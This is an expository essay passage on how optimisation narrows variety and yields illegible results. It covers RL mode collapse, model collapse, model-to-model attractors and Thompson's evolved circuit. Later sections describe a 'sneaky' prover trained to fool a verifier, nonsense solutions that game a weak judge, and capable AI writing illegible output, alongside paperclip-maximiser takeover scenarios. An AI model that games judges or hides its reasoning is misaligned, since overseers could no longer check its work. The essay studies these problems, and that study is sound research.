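Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5, but A's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.10. If we follow the equation until the model is right 99% of the time, the split between A and B goes from 60:40 to about 83:17.

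Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable and that the gap grows exponentially whatever the method of exploration or the penalty. In the example, the advantage of both correct answers shrinks towards zero as the wrong answer disappears, so the split keeps drifting but ever more slowly. A KL penalty also changes the result, because it changes the objective. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had already proved, for a simple choice between several good options and a bad one, that two common training methods end up on a single good option with probability 1 if there is no penalty and the steps are small enough. It also proved that the simpler of the two methods keeps the good options in their original proportions when a penalty is added.

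The effect also depends on the rule for updating the model. *Natural* gradient ascent, a method that adjusts each step for its effect on the probabilities, removes the factor p. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) explains that equally rewarded options then grow at the same rate, so a 60:40 split stays at 60:40. An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also suggests that the rule contributes, and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. So the drift towards one of several equally rewarded options comes from common training methods, and a maximiser that worked differently need not show it.

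Real training adds an element of chance, because a model learns from a small batch of its own answers and some correct answers happen to turn up more often than others. Lochab and colleagues started a small simulated model with equal probabilities and found that GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several answers to the same question, still collapsed onto a single arbitrary answer. Rare answers then have little chance of recovering. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2% of batches of 16.

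Sinha and colleagues' clearest experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model found both early in training, but GRPO ended up sending almost every attempt to the first because it was easier to reach. In another test, they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to propose hypotheses that fit the evidence, such as block structures that match a view from above. Samples from the GRPO model covered 32% of the valid structures, 16% of the valid causal graphs and 10% of the valid logical expressions. This training included a KL penalty, so part of the shortfall may reflect a base model that already favoured a few answers.

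### Paying for variety

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, estimated from how often it appears in the batch. This cancels the factor p. Training then settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so outcomes worth 1.00 and 0.99 get 50.25% and 49.75%. These figures exactly match those in the example with diminishing returns, because the corrected update maximises a logarithmic objective, 1.00·ln x + 0.99·ln y, instead of an additive one, with x and y now standing for probabilities.

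It worked well in the first tests. Coverage of valid block structures rose from 32% to 90%, and of logical expressions from 10% to 61%. In a search for drug-like molecules, it found 1,580 that passed a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for a standard method.

But counting repeats is useless when there are so many possible outcomes that none appears twice. If a batch contains 64 different molecules, the method multiplies every reward by 64 and so favours none of them. Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, estimate the probability differently. They divide the probability of the steps the model took by a learned estimate of how likely those steps were, given the molecule that resulted. They then drew 50,000 molecules from each trained model:

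| Method | Different molecules | Distinct high-scoring groups | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 0 | 6.54 |
| Correction by counting repeats | 17 | 0 | 4.68 |
| Correction with learned estimate | 45,794 | 70 | 4.47 |

The uncorrected model had the best average score but found no molecules above the high-score threshold of 7, while the most varied model found many. A maximiser that commits too early can therefore repeat a pattern that is not the best even by its own objective.

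Variety lowers the average reward when mediocre outcomes are common. If one outcome is worth 1 and a thousand others are worth 0.1 each, a model that chooses outcomes in proportion to their reward picks the best one only 1% of the time. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extended the correction to continuous outcomes by reducing the reward for results close to others in the batch. On a map with four equal peaks, GRPO put all its points on one peak, while the new method put about a quarter on each. The average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59 because the points were spread over the slopes as well as the summits. The method of Lochab and colleagues avoids much of this loss by evening out probability among the correct answers only, but it needs a clear line between correct and incorrect.

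Concentration may also harm the optimiser. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained two families of language models with five common methods. Accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative reasoning strategies, and show that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this loss if the best strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough. Their remedy is to suggest several approaches to each problem and stop any one from dominating. It avoided the drop and raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points. If they are right about the cause, homogenisation can lead to collapse.

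In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that variety could improve a model's solutions. They trained a model to match a spread of rewards within each batch, and the quality of its solutions to difficult combinatorial problems rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a strong reference solution.

### From one answer to one world

A model that always gives the same answer does not necessarily produce a uniform world. A city-planning AI might propose the same plan every time, and that plan might include parks, hospitals and a harbour. An AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the world with paperclips or staples would have a varied policy, but either result would be monotonous. The training results therefore do not show that advanced AI would fill the world with copies of one pattern. That prediction depends on the additive argument and on an AI actually pursuing an additive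 objective in the world.

Even a true paperclip maximiser would need mines, power stations, transport and defences before it could make many paperclips. These are complementary goods, because a mine without power produces nothing. Suppose a machine has ten years and can spend each one either making 1,000 paperclips or building a copy of itself. If it makes paperclips from the start, it ends up with 10,000. If it and all its copies spend the first nine years copying themselves, they make no paperclips in that time, but in the tenth year there are 512 machines, which make 512,000.

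The working stage would therefore look like a varied industrial economy, and uniformity would come only at the end, when the maximiser had no further use for its equipment. That end might never come. With no deadline, another year of growth could always look better than starting production, and an AI with rivals could never safely dismantle its defences. This objection changes what the world would look like, but a world full of paperclip factories would be as uninhabitable as one full of paperclips.

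The argument also assumes that units of resource are interchangeable, but sunlight is plentiful near a star and scarce far from it, and one planet has iron where another has ice. Suppose use A depends on a part made in one place, and loses 0.001 of its value for every light year the part has to travel. A is then worth 1.00 at the source and 0.99 at ten light years, and beyond that B is better. This produces two uniform zones instead of one, and more such differences would produce more zones.

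Diminishing returns could have a similar effect. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers robots that spread through space to create as much pleasure as possible. If each further improvement to a planet takes more resources than the last, the robots may do better to improve many planets moderately than to perfect each one, although a limited time horizon generally favours perfecting each one.

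Exact ties also leave room for variety that the objective does not reward, but only if that variety uses no resources. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips has no reason to prefer red ones to blue ones. But if paint uses any resources, the AI has a reason to leave all the paperclips unpainted, just as the recommender in the earlier example gave up whatever its proxy left out.

Some objectives reward variety. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave a model extra reward for taking routes through a graph that its other attempts had not used, and it explored significantly more kinds of route. They could count the kinds exactly because they had designed the graph. Outside such a setting, Goodhart's law applies to measures of variety too. For example, an AI rewarded for making as many *different* paperclips as possible could make each one slightly longer than the last.

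### Whether a uniform world would be good

Few people would want a universe of paperclips, but some have defended a universe that consists of one valuable experience repeated throughout. Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is usually called hedonium. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the researcher Carl Shulman introduced the term in 2012.

Classical utilitarianism, on which the best world has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, seems to favour repeating a single blissful pattern. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* argues that a classical utilitarian appears committed to converting all accessible matter, including humans and animals, into something like this. The forum post *hedonium is ai alignment* accepts that conclusion. It compares a fairly happy middle-class life with an equally long life of only the greatest possible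 bliss, and argues that the middle-class life has many of the signs of fulfilment while the blissful one has fulfilment itself. Defenders can add that the repetition would not cause boredom, because no copy would experience any of the others.

According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, opponents find a world of hedonium undesirable and take this as evidence that we value more than happiness. People also care about friendship, knowledge, achievement and having some say in their own lives, and such a world would contain none of these. This objection appeals to intuition, and a utilitarian can reply that our intuitions are unreliable for worlds so unlike ours. But the utilitarian case also rests on an intuition, that a trillionth copy of an experience is worth as much as the first.

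The Saturation View drops that assumption. It holds that an experience adds less value the more people have already had experiences of that kind, so the best future would contain many kinds. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that if the universe is infinite, infinitely many people may already have had every kind of experience, and then nothing anyone did would matter, including murder. Wilkinson has a similar worry about choices that depend on ancient Egypt.

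The two sides might be able to agree on what to do without settling this. If one planet in a billion were enough for everyone who wanted a varied human life, a believer in hedonium would give up only a billionth of the total by setting it aside. A person might gladly accept that loss for the sake of agreement, but an unbounded maximiser would accept it only if it got something worth more in return.

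## Measured convergence in AI output and human culture

A maximiser with an additive objective would make the world uniform because a uniform world would score highest. Variety can also shrink when nobody is maximising anything. Researchers have measured losses of variety in image models run in loops, in conversations between chatbots, in models trained on AI-written text, and in the work of people who use AI. Many of these losses may come more from shared data, shared tools or imitation than from optimisation.

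### Counting types

Simply counting types overstates variety when most of them are rare. The effective number of types corrects for this. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type, then

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two items picked at random belong to the same type. With four equally common types, each square is 0.0625, the sum is 0.25, and N is 4. If the shares are 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, the sum is 0.828 + 3 × 0.0009 = 0.831, and N is about 1.2. All four types still exist, but the collection is hardly more varied than if it had only one.

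Another version of the measure uses entropy, N = exp(−Σ p ln p), and gives more weight to rare types. It also gives 4 for four equal types, but 1.5 for the uneven shares. Both versions depend on what the researcher counts as a type.

### A loop between two image models

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) linked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. LLaVA described each picture in at most 50 words, and the generator made the next picture from that description alone. They ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using 100 deliberately varied starting prompts and seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly LLaVA chooses words.

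One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against a newsprint background, and the last showed a luxurious red sitting room. Across all 700 runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, urban night scenes and palatial interiors.

The figure of 12 is approximate. Hintze and colleagues chose it with the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding more groups stops improving the fit by much. The same method gave 14 to 20 groups for single temperature settings, even though the whole collection can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. The evidence is clearer that similar motifs appeared at every temperature.

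Some runs continued for up to 1,000 rounds. Milton writes in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that the pictures in these runs settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze and colleagues did not analyse these long runs systematically.

The motifs behave like attractors, states that a repeated process approaches from many starting points and then tends to stay in. A loop can have an attractor without trying to reach it. Suppose there are only four motifs: cathedrals, forests, kitchens and lighthouses. In each round, a picture of a forest, kitchen or lighthouse has a 10% chance of coming back as a cathedral, while a cathedral has a 1% chance of coming back as one of the other three. The shares stop changing when as many pictures enter the cathedral group as leave it. If c is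 the share of cathedrals, this happens when

0.1 × (1 − c) = 0.01 × c,

so c is 0.91 and the other motifs have 0.03 each. If all four start out equally common, cathedrals make up about 85% of the pictures after 20 rounds, and the effective number of motifs eventually falls from 4 to 1.2. A cathedral lasts 100 rounds on average before it turns into something else, so long runs would include sudden jumps. Yet nothing in this loop scores the pictures or prefers cathedrals.

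Chains of people behave similarly. In experiments the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in 1932, people reproduced stories and drawings from memory, each working from the previous person's version, and the content drifted towards what they already expected. In later experiments, people learned a mathematical relationship from examples and passed it on, and the relationship tended towards a simple form, such as a rising straight line, whatever it had been at the start.

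Hintze suspects that the image models' motifs come mostly from their training data, which reflects what people choose to photograph. The paper also mentions the models' architecture and training objectives, but its experiments can't separate these causes because they did not vary the training data. When Hintze and colleagues tried four generators with four describers, the choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator only 0.2%. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked for a description in "vivid, artistic terms", which suits dramatic scenes such as a stormy lighthouse better than ordinary ones.

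### Conversations between models

In 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual language and symbols, a pattern it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for this pattern in seven other models. Each model held five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself and was given no task. Another model then assigned overlapping stretches of 14 messages to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss.

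Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The attractor therefore appears in models from several developers, but not in every model from the same developer. The sample was small, at five conversations per model, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested.

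Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used a method that does not require a list of phases. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then subtracted each topic's average, so the result reflected how a model talked more than the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, the embeddings of different models started close together and moved apart, each model's towards its own region.

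Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of the first model's own final messages, and take a value above 1 to mean that the models are separate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average squared distance equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The ratio therefore can't be less than 1, and two models with identical sets of final messages would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, and from conversations without assigned sides, in which the models still moved apart.

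When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Pairs ranged from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which ended 68% closer, to Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 0.67, and Claude Haiku the least, at 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Mixing models therefore preserved some variety, but a resistant model could pull the others towards its own style.

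An informal catalogue, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes more endpoints of conversations between models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to design frameworks and procedures, while Grok ends up producing word salad. When the experimenter forbade GPT-5.2 to design systems or decision trees, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the two copies had produced a branching decision procedure.

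The catalogue also follows OLMo, an open model, through different stages of training. At one checkpoint in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, every conversation ended in two messages repeated word for word. Training on preferences between answers made the conversations more varied. Early in reinforcement learning they covered subjects such as physics and gene editing, but at a later checkpoint four out of five had been reduced to meditative phrases. This suggests that where conversations end up depends on more than the text a model first learned from, but the pattern could be partly chance because there were only about five conversations per checkpoint.

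### Training on a model's own output

The models in these loops and conversations did not learn from their own output. Model collapse is a loss that occurs when models do learn from it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output may have little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

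Chance alone can reduce variety. If one example in a thousand belongs to a rare type, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of that type about 37% of the time. A model that learns only from such a sample can't pass the type on. Suppose a collection starts with four equally common types, and each generation consists of 100 items drawn at random from the one before. The chance that two random items are of different types starts at 0.75 and shrinks by 1% per generation on average. After 100 generations it is 0.27, which corresponds to an effective number of about 1.4 types. Luck determines which type comes to dominate, because none scores higher than the others.

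If 10% of each generation comes from the original mix, the effective number settles at about 3.5 instead of continuing to fall. This agrees with an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on Wikipedia text that its predecessor had generated. When they kept a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new data on the internet is added to old data and does not replace it. They trained small language models on children's stories, and each generation wrote a new set of stories for the next. The error rose when these replaced the earlier stories but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept everything. They also proved a corresponding result for simple linear models. If the first generation has an error of 1 unit:

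| Training data for each generation | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data, same amount each time | 100 |
| Only the newest synthetic data, in growing amounts | about 5.2 (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) |
| All data so far, including the original | at most about 1.6 (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many generations follow. But a limit on the average error does not preserve every kind of variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces and kept all the data, later generations still produced faces of both men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories.

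*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. *Strong Model Collapse* defines collapse as a lasting gap in performance between a model trained on mixed data and one trained only on real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that keeps growing. A model that stayed 60% worse than one trained only on real data would have collapsed by the first definition but not the second.

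Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They conclude that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic versions, which mostly depend on discarding all earlier data, but that losing rare cases is a real threat. More recent work has not overturned this. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) distinguishes training on synthetic data alone from training on a mix of real and synthetic data, and cites evidence that checking synthetic data well enough can reduce the damage. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still regard model collapse as a practical risk, and recommend keeping enough real data and using watermarks to filter out AI-generated text.

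How a model generates text also matters. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and tends to leave out unusual ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors grew faster at a low temperature, which also favours probable words. Favouring probable text is a mild form of optimisation, and it adds to the losses from chance.

### Different models, similar answers

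Separate models can also give similar answers without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with matching embeddings and 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social-media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

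In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had another model label the metaphors. Of 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Dozens of other comparisons were rarer. The researchers also tested 11 other subjects, such as love and travel, and found that answers about time were among the least varied.

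The effective number of metaphors in these answers depends heavily on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues report 6.2, using the entropy version, while the inverse sum of squares gives about 3.6 for the same counts. If we leave out the answers that offered several metaphors, rivers account for 85% of the rest, the entropy version gives 1.9, and the inverse sum of squares can't be higher than 1.4.

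Schaeffer and colleagues' main criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared the answers with an undemanding baseline, answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they should be far more similar than unrelated answers. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that addressed the same request but expressed different ideas. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20–32% of pairs exceeding 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The data therefore still show some convergence, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

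Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### Writing and science

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them ask a language model for ideas. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories written without AI. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied.

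AI ideas do not always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then asked them for their own, which became examples for the next participants. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than groups that saw none, though the individual ideas were no more creative. Whether AI narrows people's ideas may therefore depend on what they would otherwise have imitated. A chatbot could broaden the ideas of a group whose members had been copying each other if it gave them different suggestions, but would narrow them if it gave everyone the same one.

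The largest study of convergence in science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, analysed 41.3 million papers. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research, and papers that built on it engaged with one another 22% less. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. The figures are observational, and ambitious scientists in fashionable fields may be quicker to adopt AI. The narrowing is modest, but the difference in citations gives individual scientists a strong reason to use AI.

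The study's explanation is that AI draws researchers towards established questions because it works best where data are plentiful. If so, the narrowing is an effect of sharing a tool, and it would happen even if the tool worked perfectly and nobody wanted science to become narrower. Optimisation may also play a part, because competition for citations, which are a proxy for good research, could strengthen the effect.

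### Finding the cause

Similar output could come from any of these causes, so a low effective number does not reveal which one is at work. Experiments can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | The same model before and after training on rewards |
| Shared data | Models of the same design, trained on different data |
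| Shared tools | People using the same AI, different AIs or none |
| Imitation | People or models that can see each other's work, and others that can't |

In a comparison close to the first one, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The answers of eight models from six developers were gloomier than people's and varied less. Llama 3.1 70B answered much like people when it had only learned to predict text. After Meta trained it to be a helpful assistant, it rated the world as less good, safe and alive, close to the average of the eight models. The later training probably caused the convergence in this case, but it combined imitation of example answers with optimisation for human preferences, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

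The same approach would work for the metaphor about time. If a model already chose the river in 80% of its answers before reward training, its data would be the likely reason, particularly since reward training with a KL penalty can leave equally good answers in their original proportions. If the share rose from 40% to 80% during reward training, optimisation would be the better explanation. If people working without AI also chose the river in 80% of cases, the models would be reproducing a human habit.

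## Why highly optimised results can be hard to understand

Some products of optimisation work well although nobody can explain how. When language models keep comparing time to a river, by contrast, anyone can see what they are doing.

A search that scores designs only on performance does not favour clear ones. Suppose a million tangled designs and a thousand tidy ones all do a job equally well. If a search is equally likely to find any of them and stops at the first, it ends with a tangled design 999 times in 1,000, even though it does not favour complexity. Human designers would mostly choose a tidy one, because they have to understand a design to build and repair it.

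### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search of this kind on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of 64 × 64 logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

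The task would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do it.

A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described each design. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. The program copied the best string into the next generation unchanged and bred the other 49, making an average of 2.7 random changes to each. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to be chosen as parents. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

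None of the first 50 designs could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the leading design mostly copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the leading design produced waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100.

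Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. Only about half of the cells had any chain of connections leading to the output. To find which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at constant values and left each one fixed unless performance fell. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them had a severe effect even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

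A human designer would avoid such effects. People divide circuits into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other. This makes a design understandable but rules out much of what the silicon can do. The evolutionary search tested whole designs on the physical chip, so it kept anything that raised the score.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows.

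Thompson worried that the circuit would not work on another chip of the same model, but tested it only on a different region of the same chip. The best design lost about 7% of its score there. Another design from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The transfer problem was therefore fairly mild, at least within one chip. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, which might make them reliable but would not make them easier to understand.

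Thompson could still predict what the circuit would do, though he could not explain how it measured time. At its usual temperature, the output stayed at 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz.

### Machine-designed radio chips

In December 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, published wireless chip designs produced by deep learning. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the AI did in hours what would have taken people weeks. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* reports that the chips combine standard circuits with structures such as antennas and signal splitters, and that the unusual designs are often more efficient than existing ones. Sengupta said the structures look random and added, "Humans cannot really understand them, but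 they can work better."

This is a designer's impression, and nobody seems to have tested how much other engineers can understand. The physics of electromagnetism is well known, so engineers can calculate how a particular shape will respond to radio waves, however odd it looks. But they lack a simple reason for choosing that shape, which would help them modify it. This has not discouraged investment. In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announced a $10 million project with government and industry, which Sengupta directs.

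### Why efficient messages look like noise

Efficiency can make a result hard to read even when it involves no strange physics. Suppose that a message uses only four letters, which occur independently of each other with these frequencies:

| Letter | Frequency | Plain code | Efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

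The plain code uses two digits per letter. The efficient code uses an average of 1.75 (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3), the lowest possible. Because A is so common, about 69% of the digits in the plain code are 0s, and an eavesdropper could notice this. In the efficient code, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so the message looks like a series of coin tosses. But anyone with the table can still read 0100110 as ABAC.

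If the digits had a pattern, the sender could use it to shorten the message further, so the shortest possible message has no pattern. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore credit Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s with showing that a message sent with optimal efficiency looks like random noise to a receiver who does not know the language. They show that if the message travels as electromagnetic radiation, the most efficient format looks like black-body radiation, the glow an object gives off because of its temperature.

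Efficient coding removes redundancy that readers depend on. A programmer can follow a stranger's code partly because it has descriptive names, comments and familiar patterns, none of which the computer needs. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) suggests that a highly capable but poorly aligned AI might write code that sacrifices readability for brevity or speed.

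This mechanism matters only when something rewards efficiency, and few real systems come close to the theoretical limit. The result also applies only to receivers who lack the code. Anyone with the table above can decode the "noise" back into an ordinary message.

### High scores for nonsense

Optimisation can also produce something meaningless if the score comes from a trained network. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a neural network would classify with high confidence. Some of the results looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the network classified them as familiar objects, such as a lion, with more than 99% confidence. The search had moved so far from the photographs the network had learned from that its scores for these images meant very little, as in extremal Goodhart.

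Kirchner and colleagues found similar nonsense in text when they trained a language model to write wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, which leaves 48. A solution that the smaller model rated highly never works this out. Instead, it discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", says that women who sell lemonade often have lots of relatives, and suggests that fate may have been involved.

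Thompson's circuit did tell the tones apart, while the lemonade solution only achieved a high score. People who cannot follow a result may be unable to tell whether it works or only scores well, so they need a test that does not depend on the judge used to train the system. They could check the circuit with an oscilloscope and can check the lemonade solution with arithmetic, but such a test is much harder to find for something like a long-term economic plan.

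### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Solutions with correct answers can also become hard to follow. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer and it began solving each problem in several ways. Later, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

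OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that human contractors, given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right, made nearly twice as many errors with highly optimised solutions as with less optimised ones. The main study collected almost 16,000 judgements, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But because of the time limit, the study measured how quickly people could check a solution, and some of the solutions might have made sense to a reader who had ten minutes.

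To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. One, the prover, writes solutions. The other, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The verifier's original training used only about a thousandth as much computing power. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
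2. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns them for incorrect solutions that do.

The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions, so an old trick stops working in the next round. Ideally, the helpful prover would always give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier would reject every incorrect one. Neural networks cannot meet that standard, but the verifiers did become harder to fool, especially the larger ones.

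By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model. But the prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a legibility tax.

The method also seems to need a verifier of the right size. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues admit that better settings might have fixed either problem. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler over time, and contractors spotted fewer of them, although this evidence comes from a small pilot that they consider potentially flawed.

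The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model only to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check, while keeping the same answers. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar. A translation can justify an answer without describing how the first model found it, and for a mathematics problem that may be enough. A translation would be less useful for something like Thompson's circuit, because a proof that the circuit can distinguish the tones would not explain how it does so.

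### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn from a system that cannot explain itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that would be new to the best human players.

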